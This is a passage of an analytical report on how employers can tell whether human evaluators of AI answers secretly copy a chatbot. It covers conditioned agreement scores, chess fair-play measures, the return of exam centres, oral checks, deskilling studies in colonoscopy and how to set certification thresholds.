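| **First physician: incorrect** | 9 | 9 |

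The physicians agree on 82 of these answers. Each says "correct" 82% of the time, so their verdicts on different answers in the group match with probability 0.82² + 0.18² = 0.705. Their score is 0.82 − 0.705 = 0.115. They both reject 9 answers, although chance would produce about 3. For about 8 of those 9, the AI was wrong and both physicians noticed.

Evaluators who copy the AI call every answer in this group correct. Their verdicts always match, whether they judge the same answer or different ones, so they score zero. A copier paired with an honest physician also scores zero.

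| Pair | Agreement on the same answer | Score without Z | Score with Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two honest physicians | 82% | 0.32 | 0.115 |
| One honest, one copying | 82% | 0.32 | 0 |
| Both copying | 100% | 0.50 | 0 |

The score estimates the information that two people's answers share beyond what Z already contains. If Xᵢ and Xⱼ are the two people's answers, Zhang and colleagues define this as

I(Xᵢ; Xⱼ | Z) = Σ_z Pr(z) · Σ_{a,b} |Pr(Xᵢ = a, Xⱼ = b | z) − Pr(Xᵢ = a | z) · Pr(Xⱼ = b | z)|

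For each AI answer z, the formula compares how often each pair of answers a and b occurs with how often it would occur if the two people's answers were unrelated. In the example, all four cells differ from chance by 0.0576, so I is 0.23. The expected score is half of that because it includes only the pairs that occur more often than chance.

If a question has more than two possible answers, different answers can also count as agreement. On a five-point scale, for example, "A is slightly better" might count as agreeing with "A is clearly better" if the two answers occur on the same question more often than chance would predict.

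The tester has to choose the right AI. Suppose both evaluators copy a second chatbot, also 90% accurate, whose errors have a correlation of 0.25 with those of the tester's AI. They would score 0.23, twice the honest physicians' score, because the tester has removed only part of what the two evaluators share.

### How well it identifies cheats

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on two collections of judgements, treating people as the standard of quality for both. In the first, crowd workers labelled 3,459 social media comments as hateful, offensive or toxic, with five workers per comment. The second contained 10,461 comparisons between two AI answers, each rated by two ordinary raters and two experts.

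Neither collection records who cheated, so Zhang and colleagues replaced some workers with simulated cheats. Up to 20% copied every answer from an AI, up to 20% answered at random, and up to 20% gave the most common answer nine times out of ten. They measured success by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen honest worker scores higher than a randomly chosen cheat. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

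One of the comparison methods was a classic estimator that Dawid and Skene published in 1979. It starts with a guess at the correct answers, uses that guess to estimate how often each worker makes each kind of mistake, and then revises the answers to give reliable workers more weight. It repeats these steps until the results settle. But if enough workers copy the same AI, they can pull the estimated answers towards their own, which makes them look reliable.

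The table shows the average AUC on the preference comparisons, depending on which model the AI cheats copied.

| Model copied | Correlated agreement | Dawid and Skene | Conditioned agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.85 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.86 | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Phi-3.5 mini | 0.82 | 0.97 | 0.93 |

The conditioned score made a large difference only against GPT-4, the strongest of the five models. Before conditioning, GPT-4's answers shared more information with a human rater's than two experts' answers shared with each other, so people who copied it looked like unusually good raters. People who copied the weaker models stood out even without conditioning, and Dawid and Skene's method caught them at least as well as the conditioned score did. In the worst tenth of the GPT-4 trials, both older methods had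 an AUC of 0.43 or less, so they usually ranked cheats above honest workers. The conditioned score's AUC stayed above 0.77 in nine out of ten trials.

On the social media comments, the conditioned score beat correlated agreement by at most 0.02 when the cheaters copied GPT-4. For most of the other models, the advantage was around 0.1.

An AUC of 0.85 is useful for deciding whose work to check but far too low to justify accusing anyone. If the scores of honest workers and cheats followed bell curves of the same width, a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of honest workers would catch only about one cheat in five. Some of the original workers scored below the average cheat. Zhang and colleagues suggest that these workers may have had harder questions or may have been cheating themselves. Because of the second possibility, nobody knows how accurate the reported AUCs are, since they were calculated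 as if every original worker were honest.

The tester doesn't need the AI's answer to every question. With answers to half of them, the score beat correlated agreement in nearly every test, and a fifth were sometimes enough. If the tester doesn't know which model the cheats use, Zhang and colleagues suggest calculating the score separately for each likely model and keeping the lowest. This worked when cheats chose at random between two models and the tester had answers from both, but it can't help if they use a model the tester didn't try.

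Evaluators also need to have answered enough of the same questions. Aznag, Bowers and colleagues (2026) prove in *Sample Complexity of Peer Prediction* that the minimum is four when two people share a fixed number of yes-or-no questions. With three or fewer, no score can correctly measure shared information on average without being zero for everyone. Two reviewers at a conference rarely have four papers in common. Zhang and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing each person with many others, but they must assume that the evaluators are similar and the questions are equally hard.

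### People who mix their own view with the AI's

Zhang and colleagues prove that honesty earns the highest score under two strict assumptions. Once the tester knows Z, a cheat's AI answers must give almost no further information about the truth, and almost none about other cheats' answers. Neither assumption held in their tests. Even when the cheats and the tester used the same model, separately generated answers were still correlated after conditioning on Z, probably because a model's answers tend to vary on the same questions each time.

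If every cheat copies or guesses on some questions and answers the rest honestly, the method needs only the weaker assumption that two honest people share more information beyond Z than two copiers do, or than a copier and an honest person do. This held in almost every comparison where the tester used the same model as the cheats. The exception was GPT-4 on the preference comparisons, where two copies shared 0.256 beyond Z and two human raters only 0.225. The method still worked fairly well, presumably because at most a fifth of the workers copied GPT-4, so the method mostly compared them with workers who hadn't copied it.

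The weaker assumption doesn't cover people who form their own view and then combine it with the AI's. Zhang and colleagues construct a case in which two such people outscore two honest ones, but they dismiss such strategies as complex and impractical. This seems wrong, because reading an AI's suggestion and then making up one's mind is an ordinary way to work. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) describes an experiment in which 410 annotators labelled text, some with suggestions from a language model. Those who saw suggestions weren't faster, but they felt more confident and moved their labels strongly towards the model's.

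In the medical example, a physician who judges every answer, then switches to the AI's verdict in half of the cases where they disagree, scores 0.058 with an honest colleague. A physician who copies the AI's verdicts on a random half of the answers, without reading them, gets the same score. Both produce the same pattern of verdicts, so no analysis of the verdicts could tell them apart.

A more skilful physician might use the AI only to catch slips, deferring whenever the AI is right and keeping their own verdict when they correctly spot an AI error. This physician scores 0.130 with an honest colleague, higher than the 0.115 of someone who never looked at the AI. The score therefore can't establish whether an evaluator used help. It measures what the verdicts contain that the AI could not have supplied, which matters more to some employers.

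### Agreement with the machine

Move-matching in chess has the opposite weakness, because a high match rate can indicate either skill or cheating. Regan needs the player's rating to tell them apart, and evaluators usually have no such rating.

An honest physician who is right about every answer would agree with a 90% accurate chatbot 90% of the time, compared with 82% for an ordinary honest colleague. Over 200 verdicts, a simple count of agreements would give the better physician a z-score of 2.9, which looks suspicious. Agreeing with the AI does not in itself raise or lower the conditioned score, which in this case rises with skill. The perfect physician scores 0.144 when paired with an ordinary colleague, compared with 0.115 for two ordinary physicians.

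An evaluator can add information without being more accurate than the AI. Alur, Laine and colleagues (*Auditing for Human Expertise*, 2023) studied doctors' decisions to admit or discharge emergency patients with gastrointestinal bleeding. They paired patients with nearly identical values on the nine inputs to a standard risk score, then randomly swapped the doctors' decisions within pairs. If the doctors had known nothing beyond those inputs, the swapped decisions should have fitted the patients' outcomes about as well as the real ones. The real decisions fitted better, even though the risk score was arguably more accurate overall than the doctors.

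Those doctors had met their patients, so they could notice things the score left out. An evaluator who grades a chatbot's written answer usually sees the same text as any AI that checks it. The evaluator can add something only by knowing more or reasoning better about that text, and AI models are improving at both.

### A signal that shrinks as AI improves

Honest physicians beat copiers in the example because they notice the AI's mistakes. If the AI makes fewer mistakes, the difference shrinks, even though the physicians are as skilled as before. When an AI is right with probability a, and two honest physicians are each right 90% of the time, their expected score is

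1.28 · a(1 − a)

The last column of the table shows how many questions a tester would need for an honest physician's expected score to be five standard deviations above a copier's, with one comparison per question against an honest colleague.

| Accuracy of the AI | Honest pair's score | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.115 | about 560 |
| 95% | 0.061 | about 1,600 |
| 99% | 0.013 | about 30,000 |

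Zhang and colleagues tested five models from 2024 or earlier, and today's best models are much stronger. If GPT-4 already shared more with human raters than experts shared with each other, a current model probably leaves less for an honest rater to add. Measuring how much less would require repeating the test with current models.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, define the value that one source adds to another as

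R(both sources) − R(the second source alone)

where R is the best average result that anyone could achieve with that information. They point out that a low value has two possible explanations. Either the first source contains little useful information, or the second already contains it. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) makes the same point about an AI that advises an expert, since an AI that gets better only at what the expert already knows adds hardly anything. An evaluator's low score is therefore ambiguous. It could come from copying, from incompetence, or from real expertise that the AI now shares.

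A high score also becomes harder to interpret. Suppose the AI is always right, and physicians get half of the hardest tenth of questions wrong but only 5% of the rest. Two honest physicians would then score about 0.036, entirely because they tend to make mistakes on the same questions. Zhang and colleagues accept that their method could reward the wrong kind of agreement if AI becomes much better than people. A high score would then still be some evidence that the evaluators had worked without the AI, but no longer that they were good at the job. Chess engines have been much better than people for a long time, so people can use an engine to detect cheats, whose play lacks ordinary human mistakes.

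Better AI also weakens an evaluator's incentive to check its answers. Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, analyse people who can either check an AI's answer or submit it unchecked. Suppose checking takes 50 cents' worth of an evaluator's time and always catches a mistake. If the AI is wrong one time in ten, the employer must pay a bonus of at least $5 per correct answer to make checking worthwhile. If the AI is wrong one time in a hundred, the bonus must be at least $50. Yin and colleagues prove that some version of this problem affects every payment scheme based only on accuracy, including schemes that pay for agreement with other people. More complicated schemes can slow the rise in cost, but the cost still has no upper limit. An employer who paid by the conditioned score would have to raise the pay per point about ninefold as the AI's accuracy rose from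 90% to 99%.

One proposed solution is to make the AI give wrong answers on purpose in a small share of tasks and pay a bonus to anyone who corrects them. The incentive to check then depends on how often the employer plants mistakes, even if the AI rarely makes its own. This works only if the evaluator relies on an AI that the employer controls, since another company's chatbot may give the right answer.

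## Testing people where no AI can reach them

The methods described so far involve inferring from finished work how someone produced it. An employer can instead control the conditions under which people work, so that good work must be their own. Chess organisers do this at tournaments, and professional bodies do it in exam halls.

### Keeping help out of a chess game

FIDE's *Fair Play Protection Measures* (2024) set three levels of security. The highest is for world championships and other major events, which need one fair play specialist for every 50 or 100 players, depending on the type of event. These specialists may not also serve as arbiters. At the lowest level, organisers need only one security device from a list that includes hand-held metal detectors and thermal cameras.

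A chess player who wants help needs an engine within reach or an accomplice who can follow the game and pass on a move. At major European championships, the European Chess Union's *European Anti-cheating rules* ban players' own pens and watches and delay internet broadcasts by 15 minutes. Each measure makes one kind of help harder to get, but none prevents it completely.

| Measure | What it makes harder | What can still get through |
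|---|---|---|
| Bans on phones, watches and pens | Consulting an engine directly | A device hidden under clothing |
| Scans at the entrance | Carrying in a hidden device | A device that someone left in the building earlier |
| Venue checks and separate toilets | Picking up a device or meeting an accomplice | A signal from someone in the hall |
| Separate areas for spectators | Talking to an accomplice | A gesture from a distance |
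| Delayed broadcasts | Following the game from outside | Help on a move that takes longer than the delay |
| Random checks during and after games | Using a device that the first scan missed | Cheating by players whom nobody checks |

Officials at the 2025 World Cup used a non-linear scanner, which detects the semiconductors in electronic devices even when the devices are switched off, according to The Bridge, a sports website. They also compared players' Intrinsic Performance Ratings with their Elo ratings and watched anyone with a large gap more closely. The comparison is too uncertain to decide a case, but it is a reasonable way to choose whom to watch, because an honest player flagged by mistake only gets some extra attention.

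The broadcast delay works best when players move quickly. If each player takes three minutes per move, the game will be two or three moves further on by the time an outside accomplice sees a position. But a player who expects a signal can spend more than 15 minutes on one critical move, and Keren's simulation showed that even one well-timed engine move is a large advantage.

For online events, FIDE (2021) allows officials to require a camera and a shared screen. Officials can also ask players at any time to show the room and the computer's Task Manager, which lists the programs it is running. These checks make it harder to run a chess engine on the same computer or keep a helper in the room, but a player could still use a second device outside the camera's view. Organisers must take legal advice on privacy and child safeguarding before they impose the checks, and they normally delete recordings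 after a year. An employer who wanted cameras in evaluators' homes would face similar privacy questions.

### The return of exam centres

Many professional bodies let candidates take exams at home during the COVID-19 pandemic. Several moved the exams back to test centres in 2025 and 2026. AI was one reason, but not all of these bodies mention it.

The Association of Chartered Certified Accountants (ACCA) has held its scheduled exams in test centres since March 2026, except in countries where it has no centre. In its *FAQs on the limited availability of remote exams*, ACCA says only that it is concerned about security "as technology evolves". City AM's *Accountancy body reverts to in-person exams over AI cheating fears* reports that ACCA found online exams too difficult to police because of the AI tools available to students.

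Until 2024, candidates of the Institute and Faculty of Actuaries (IFoA), a British body, took their exams online without supervision and could use the web. IFoA (2024) announced an end to this because some candidates had cheated. It planned to keep the exams online but watch candidates through their cameras and microphones and block every website except the exam's. However, the proctoring software had technical problems in testing, and some employers were worried about hosting it, so IFoA moved most of the April 2025 exams to centres. IFoA's *Lifelong learning* also lists a lower risk of AI misuse as a benefit of banning notes and web access. In-person supervision was expensive, and candidates paid 10% more for the next session, according to IFoA's *September 2025 exam delivery*.

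*Delivery of MRCP(UK) written examinations and SCEs from 2026*, from Britain's Federation of the Royal Colleges of Physicians, also gives technical failures as a reason for returning to centres, after problems with remote proctoring disrupted two exams. Its other reason is long-term security. The Institute of Actuaries of India's *Transition to the Centre-Based Online Examination format from November 2026* (2026) mentions security and integrity, but not AI.

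The Law School Admission Council has required most candidates to take the LSAT, the American law school admission test, in person since August 2026. ABA Journal's *LSAT moves to in-person testing in August after China cheating scandal* links the decision to services in mainland China that helped people cheat on the remote test.

LSAC also provides one of the few measured comparisons of remote and in-person testing. About 40% of its candidates tested remotely, but they accounted for most of the scores it held for checks. If they accounted for just over half, a remote candidate was about 1.5 times as likely as an in-person one to have a score held. That doesn't prove that remote candidates cheated more, because a held score is not a finding of cheating. People who intend to cheat may also prefer to take the test at home. The comparison also doesn't show how many cheats remote proctoring misses.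 To measure that, researchers could ask volunteers to cheat and count how many the proctors catch.

An employer could rent existing exam centres, and the accountancy body ACCA uses centres in more than 90 countries. But a company with 10,000 evaluators would need 200 sessions of 50 people to test everyone once.

### Asking evaluators to explain their verdicts

Oral questioning is a cheaper check. Suppose a company randomly picks five of the 200 verdicts a physician has submitted. In a supervised interview, an examiner shows the physician the answer that each verdict judged and asks what was right or wrong with it. A physician who forwarded the answers to an AI without reading them has to work out the reasons on the spot.

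The chance that the five include at least one copied verdict is 41% if the physician copied 20 of the 200 verdicts from a chatbot, and 97% if the physician copied 100. A company that only counted how often verdicts matched the chatbot's would need thousands of verdicts to expose someone who copied one in ten.

The examiner still has to recognise a copied verdict. A skilled specialist can explain a verdict that came from a chatbot, while an honest evaluator may have forgotten why they rejected an answer three weeks ago. In an invented example, evaluators might fail to explain 10% of the verdicts they reached themselves and 60% of those they copied, and the company might treat three failures out of five as a warning. A company could measure the first rate by interviewing people about verdicts they reached under supervision.

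| Evaluator | Chance of a warning |
|---|---|
| Copied nothing | 0.9% |
| Copied one verdict in ten | 2.7% |
| Copied everything | 68% |

The interview mainly catches people who copy everything. It also has the same base-rate problem as statistical tests. If 100 of the company's 10,000 evaluators copied everything and the rest copied nothing, interviewing all 10,000 would produce about 68 correct warnings and 85 false ones. A warning therefore justifies inviting someone to a supervised test, but not dismissing them.

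Oral examinations can also be unreliable because the result depends on which questions are asked and who asks them. If each question were as informative as one X-ray image in the first half-year of Buser and colleagues' airport study, a five-question interview would have a reliability of 0.11. If each question were as informative as five images, the reliability would be 0.39, still far too low for decisions about individuals. Having examiners mark the same interview independently would at least show how often they disagree.

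The interview also needs to be in person, because a chatbot can listen to a video call and display answers on the candidate's screen. Choosing people at random would make the process less accusatory. When the IFoA investigated suspected cheating in its September 2024 exams, it told candidates that a request for information was not a sign of suspicion, which is easier to believe if everyone has the same chance of receiving one.

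### People who will not work without AI

An employer also needs to know how well people normally do without AI, and people willing to help measure this are becoming harder to find. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had this problem in an experiment on how much AI speeds up programming. Starting in August 2025, it paid 57 experienced developers $50 an hour to work on their own open-source projects. The developers chose their tasks in advance, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one.

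An increasing share of developers did not want to do half of their work without AI, and some declined to take part for that reason. Among those surveyed, 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without it. One developer admitted avoiding issues that AI could finish in two hours but would otherwise take 20 hours. Another completed none of the tasks for which METR had ruled out AI. The pay was also lower than the $150 an hour METR had paid in its previous study, which probably discouraged some people too.

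The experiment therefore gave little information about the effect of AI. Developers from the earlier study took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and new recruits took 4% less, but both margins of error included zero. METR believes the real speedup was probably larger, because the missing developers and tasks were the ones AI was likely to help most.

The same selection could distort a benchmark for overseers. Suppose half of all evaluators rely heavily on AI and would judge 70% of cases correctly without it, while the other half would judge 85% correctly. If everyone in the second group agrees to an unaided test but only one in five of the first group does, the measured average will be 82.5%, though the true average is 77.5%. An honest evaluator of average ability will then look five points below standard, and someone who secretly uses AI to improve from 77.5% to 82.5% will look average.

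The benchmark could also be too low if the best evaluators have adopted AI most enthusiastically and refuse the test. An honest expert could then look suspiciously good. Separately, if people hold back the tasks they find hardest without AI, their unaided results will look better than they should.

METR is considering fixed tasks, higher pay and shorter, more intensive experiments. Fixed tasks would stop participants from avoiding difficult ones, but some people would still refuse to take part. Professional exams largely avoid refusals because nobody can qualify without taking them. An employer could make an unaided test compulsory, though it would learn only about the people who still applied.

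### How long a certificate stays true

A person who passes an unaided test may lose some of that skill after using AI at work. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In late 2021, the centres introduced an AI that marks possible growths on the screen, and used it on some days but not others.

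Before the AI arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. In the three months or so after it arrived, they found one in 22.4% of the 648 patients they examined with the AI off. The 95% confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

The fall may have had other causes. The total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, mainly because Poland had suspended its screening programme and the centres could take more patients from their waiting lists. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggests the heavier workload could explain the result. He also asks whether doctors with an average of more than 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, or had just changed their habits.

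With the AI on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, still fewer than before the AI arrived, although trials generally find that AI raises the rate. A change in workload or patients could have lowered the rate both with and without the AI. Budzyń and colleagues suggest instead that earlier trials exaggerated the benefit of AI because using it had already made the doctors worse at working unaided. Their study can't show which explanation is right. The number of advanced adenomas found per colonoscopy hardly changed, at 0.062 before and 0.063 after.

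A doctor told The Hospitalist that his own detection rate could vary by 8% or more by chance in such a small dataset. He is right about individuals, since the 19 doctors averaged about 42 colonoscopies each before the AI arrived, which gives one doctor's rate a standard deviation of about seven percentage points. His objection is weaker for the whole group's result, because the confidence interval already allows for chance.

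A later trial in Norway found no clear loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. They counted the examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI removal |
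|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's rate after the AI was gone differed significantly from its rate before. But the margin of error for the experienced doctors allows a fall of about five percentage points, close to the Polish result. The inexperienced doctors also gained practice during the average of about 17 months between the first and last phases, which could have hidden a loss.

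The two studies also measured skill at different times. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss of skill may disappear once doctors have worked without AI for a while. If so, an evaluator who spent two weeks practicing without AI before an exam might recover the skill in time to pass, then lose it again after returning to work with AI.

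A retest would be more informative on an ordinary working day, with the AI switched off and no warning. In a letter about the Polish study, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) make the related proposal that hospitals schedule periods of work or simulation without AI and measure performance with and without it separately.

The evidence is too weak to set a retesting interval. *Augmentation or erosion?* concludes that existing studies do not establish how large or lasting losses of skill are. If the fall in the Polish study was a real loss of skill, it appeared within three months, and a certificate valid for several years would last far too long. If the fall came from a heavier workload, the study gives no reason to retest so often.

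Retesting individuals would also miss a loss of this size. Suppose an evaluator's accuracy falls from 90% to 84%. Their expected score on a 50-question test falls by three questions, but the difference between two such scores has a standard deviation of about 3.3 questions. The company would need about 490 questions per test to have an 80% chance of detecting the fall at the usual 5% significance level.

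A company can detect a general decline much more easily. If it gives 50 evaluators 50 questions each, and later gives them 50 more of equal difficulty, it can measure the change in their average accuracy with an uncertainty of only about one percentage point. It could do this every few months and retest everyone if the average fell.

### What people do after they pass

Chess officials supervise the games that count, whereas an employer may rely on a certificate from a supervised test of an hour or a day for years of unsupervised work. The test also covers few cases. If a candidate judges 27 of 30 cases correctly in a supervised hour, the 95% confidence interval for their true accuracy runs from about 74% to 97%.

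The exam also differs from the job. If an AI system is wrong in 2% of cases, a realistic set of 30 answers has a 55% chance of containing no errors. To test whether candidates catch errors, examiners have to include many more, and candidates know to look for them. Someone who catches a dangerous dose in an exam may miss one in the 300th answer they review at work.

Passing a supervised test doesn't guarantee that an evaluator will use the skill later. If Osmani is right that the Polish doctors had changed their habits, they might still have passed an exam, because people tend to look more carefully when they know someone is assessing them.

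To learn what evaluators do after they pass, an employer could bring some of the real work into the supervised room. Suppose the employer randomly splits 2,000 answers so that a physician judges 1,000 there and 1,000 at home. Without help, the physician agrees with a particular chatbot 82% of the time in both places. If the physician forwards half of the home answers to that chatbot, agreement at home rises to 91%. The difference is about six times its standard error, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance.

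This comparison uses the physician's own supervised work as the standard, so the company does not need a rating or an average for other evaluators. But the company still needs to know which chatbot the physician might use, and people may work differently at home for innocent reasons. The comparison also often misses occasional help. If the physician forwarded one home answer in ten, agreement would rise by only 1.8 percentage points, about one standard error.

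## Which skill to certify and who must prove it

An employer who tests evaluators under supervision still has to decide whether to let them use AI during the test. Some would ban it to certify unaided skill, because an overseer has to notice when the tool is wrong. Others would rather certify assisted performance, because people now do the job with AI and may never have to work without it. The better choice depends largely on which AI provides the help.

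### Which AI is helping

Suppose an AI system answers 1,000 medical questions and gets 100 of them wrong. A physician has to mark each answer as correct or incorrect. Working alone, the physician gives the right verdict 80% of the time, both on correct answers and on incorrect ones. Alternatively, the physician could pass on the verdicts of another AI that is right 90% of the time. The table compares three such AIs, which differ only in how much their errors overlap with the system's.

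| Source of the verdicts | Right verdicts out of 1,000 | Wrong answers caught out of 100 | Good answers rejected out of 900 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The physician alone | 800 | 80 | 180 |
| The same system, standing by all its answers | 900 | 0 | 0 |
| An AI whose errors have a correlation of 0.25 with the system's | 900 | 68 | 68 |
| An AI whose errors are unrelated to the system's | 900 | 90 | 90 |

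If a test counted only right verdicts, the three AIs would score equally, and a physician who copied any of them would score higher than one who worked alone. But a physician who checks the system's answers by asking the system itself approves all of them, including the wrong ones. A real model would probably withdraw a few of its mistakes if asked, but the physician would still miss most of them.

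The physician who uses unrelated help catches more errors than the physician working alone and rejects half as many good answers. If such help were easy to find, certifying assisted performance would make sense. But AI models tend to make the same mistakes, and the correlation of 0.25 in the table is about what Gorbett and colleagues measured between open-weight models. Also, if the physician only forwards the answers, the company could query the second AI itself and save the physician's fee.

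An assisted test therefore has to show what the person adds. Let a be the tool's accuracy, r the share of cases the person gets right when the tool is right, and w the share they get right when it is wrong. The person's overall score is

a·r + (1 − a)·w

Someone who always follows a tool that is right 95% of the time scores 95%. Someone who overrules 2% of the tool's correct suggestions but corrects 60% of its wrong ones scores 96.1%. If the two answered separate sets of questions, an employer would need about 5,500 answers from each to have an 80% chance of telling them apart by their overall scores. On 20 questions that the tool gets wrong, the first person scores zero and the second averages 12. An assisted test should include plenty of such questions and score them separately.

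Unaided skill doesn't guarantee a high w either. In the mammogram experiment described earlier, wrong suggestions misled even very experienced readers, who would presumably have done well in a test without AI. If overseers will see an AI's suggestions at work, an employer needs to know whether they can resist a bad one, and an unaided test doesn't measure that.

### What people add to a strong AI

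*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) measured how much human answers could improve on an AI's. Its 1,886 questions came from nine sources and covered expert knowledge, factual accuracy, long documents and the detection of deceptive AI behaviour. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini answered each question 20 times, and its most common answer counted as the AI's. Three to five people also answered each question. They came from a pool of 420 people on the platform Prolific who had experience evaluating AI models but were not experts in the subjects.

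Xu and colleagues dropped one of the nine sources because the AI answered 98.3% of its questions correctly. They used some of the remaining questions to set rules for choosing between the human and AI answers, based on how confident each side was, and tested the rules on the other 952. The AI was right on 68.9% of those and the majority of the human raters on 49.9%. The best combination reached 69.3%, 0.4 percentage points more than the AI alone.

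People could have contributed more than that gain. On 8.9% of questions, the AI was wrong and the people were right, so someone who always knew which answer to trust could have reached about 78% accuracy. The rules failed to find those questions because the AI was often just as confident when it was wrong as when it was right. On the deception questions, its confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones.

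In a second experiment, Xu and colleagues showed people the AI's two likeliest answers, with a short explanation of each. They used questions on which the AI had been least confident and reported results for 122 of them. Individual accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the AI's 37.7%. People improved by 17.4 points on questions the AI got right and by 5.3 points on those it got wrong, though the smaller gain could easily have been chance. About two-thirds of the overall gain therefore came from the 38% of questions the AI had answered correctly.

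Xu and colleagues attribute this pattern to overreliance on the AI, and they describe people using wrong suggestions as a shortcut on tedious tasks. Their explanation is reasonable, but accuracy did not fall on the questions the AI got wrong, and those questions may have been harder for everyone. Under either explanation, a rise in assisted scores was poor evidence that people had become better at catching the AI's mistakes.

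The study let its "unassisted" participants use the internet and AI tools, provided they did not rely exclusively on AI. Xu and colleagues disabled copying and pasting, but nobody knows how much help people took. The 49.9% is therefore not a reliable measure of unaided skill. Anyone who took answers from a chatbot would have tended to repeat GPT-5-mini's mistakes, which would make the people look less useful than they were.

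Experts might also have added more, and a stronger model would probably have left less to add. The study had only about a 5% chance of detecting a gain as small as 0.4 points, so the gain could be zero. On one set of 60 deception transcripts, people scored 83.3% and the AI scored 81.7%, a difference of one transcript.

Other work shows that a team can do better. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), people managed stock after seeing recommendations from a language model, which had itself seen those of a conventional planning algorithm. They scored 0.534 on average, compared with 0.484 for the better of two alternatives: people who saw only the algorithm's recommendations, and the language model without people. The gain of about 10% is very unlikely to be due to chance. If a company's stock managers work with AI, testing them without it would not measure the performance the company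 gets.

Such gains may not be typical. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026), a mathematical study of what teams can gain by combining judgements, puts the share of human-AI teams that underperform at 70%. The stock managers' task also differed from that of most overseers. Their employer wants good orders and can judge them by sales and leftover stock, but an employer who hires someone to check an AI often has no later result to judge by.

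### Chess with engines allowed

Correspondence chess shows what happens to assisted results when the tool is very strong. Players have days to consider each move, and the International Correspondence Chess Federation lets them use engines. Jon Edwards, who won its 32nd world championship (2020–2022), reports in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (2023) that he won only two games in the final, one of them because of a clerical error.

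According to *32nd ICCF WC statistics*, a post on Chess.com's forum, 119 of the final's 136 games ended in draws. One player lost 13 of the other 17, and only four of the 120 games without that player had a winner. Nickel (2025) reports in *Not all draws are the same* that by late 2025, about 98% of games in many correspondence tournaments were ending in draws.

Results like these carry little information about the players. Each finalist played 16 games. A finalist good enough to win one game in 30 and never lose would still have a 58% chance of drawing all 16, the same results as someone who copied the engine's moves throughout.

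Edwards doesn't think the best computer decided the championship. In *Human Champion of Computer Chess* (2023), he describes his new ideas and long-term plans as "computer checked but human inspired and directed". In one game from the final, he carried out part of a four-step plan to force an opposing pawn forward. He judged that finishing it would take more than 50 moves without a capture or pawn move, which would have made the game a draw, so he tried something else and drew anyway. His planning may well have been beyond the engines of the time, but it didn't change the result.

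His clearest wins through research came before the newest engines, which he writes have made it very hard to win at the top level. Nickel describes a tournament of 78 games, begun in November 2025, that tries to separate the players again. A player who draws with more material on the board gets three points and the opponent one, instead of two each. This finer scale could reveal differences that draws conceal, but some of those differences might come from the players' computers. An employer who scored AI-assisted evaluators more finely also couldn't be sure whether the differences came from the evaluators or their AI.

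### Fitting the test to the job

If an employer hires someone as a second check on an AI, the certificate should cover unaided skill, because that is what the person contributes when the AI is wrong. If the person will work with a particular tool, the employer should also test them with that tool on cases the tool gets wrong. A high score with AI assistance on ordinary cases is enough only if the employer cares about the finished work, can measure its quality, and would accept the same work from the tool alone.

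Some work needs less of either skill because a machine can check it. If an AI writes a mathematical proof in a formal language, a proof checker can test every step, so nobody has to search for gaps in the reasoning. Someone still has to confirm that the formal statement means what the mathematician intended, which takes skill but is a much smaller job than reviewing the whole proof. Medical advice and most other work that evaluators grade have no such checker.

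### Different burdens for accusations and certificates

A company that accuses an evaluator of secretly using AI should have to prove it. FIDE's presumption of cheating is a contested exception. With a certificate, it is reasonable to ask the candidate for proof, because denying the certificate need not imply that they did anything wrong, only that they have not yet shown the skill. Candidates can also supply this proof. A physician can demonstrate skill in a supervised test, but has almost no way to show that they used no chatbot last month.

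How much proof to demand depends on the cost of each mistake. Let P be the probability that the candidate has the skill, C₁ the cost of a wrong yes (certifying someone who lacks it) and C₂ the cost of a wrong no (refusing someone who has it). Saying yes has an expected cost of (1 − P)·C₁, and saying no has an expected cost of P·C₂. Saying yes is therefore cheaper when

P > C₁ / (C₁ + C₂)

The threshold is 50% if the two mistakes are equally bad, and 67% if a false certificate is twice as bad as a false refusal.

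Suppose that 70% of the applicants for a reviewing job have the skill, and that a false certificate does nine times as much harm as a false refusal. The threshold for certifying is then 9/(9 + 1), or 90%. An applicant offers an excellent record of past work, done at home. People without the skill can get equally good records by using AI, so the probability that this applicant has the skill remains 70%. Certifying 100 such applicants would do 270 units of harm, where one unit is the harm from one false refusal. Refusing them all would do only 70, so the company should not issue a certificate on this evidence.

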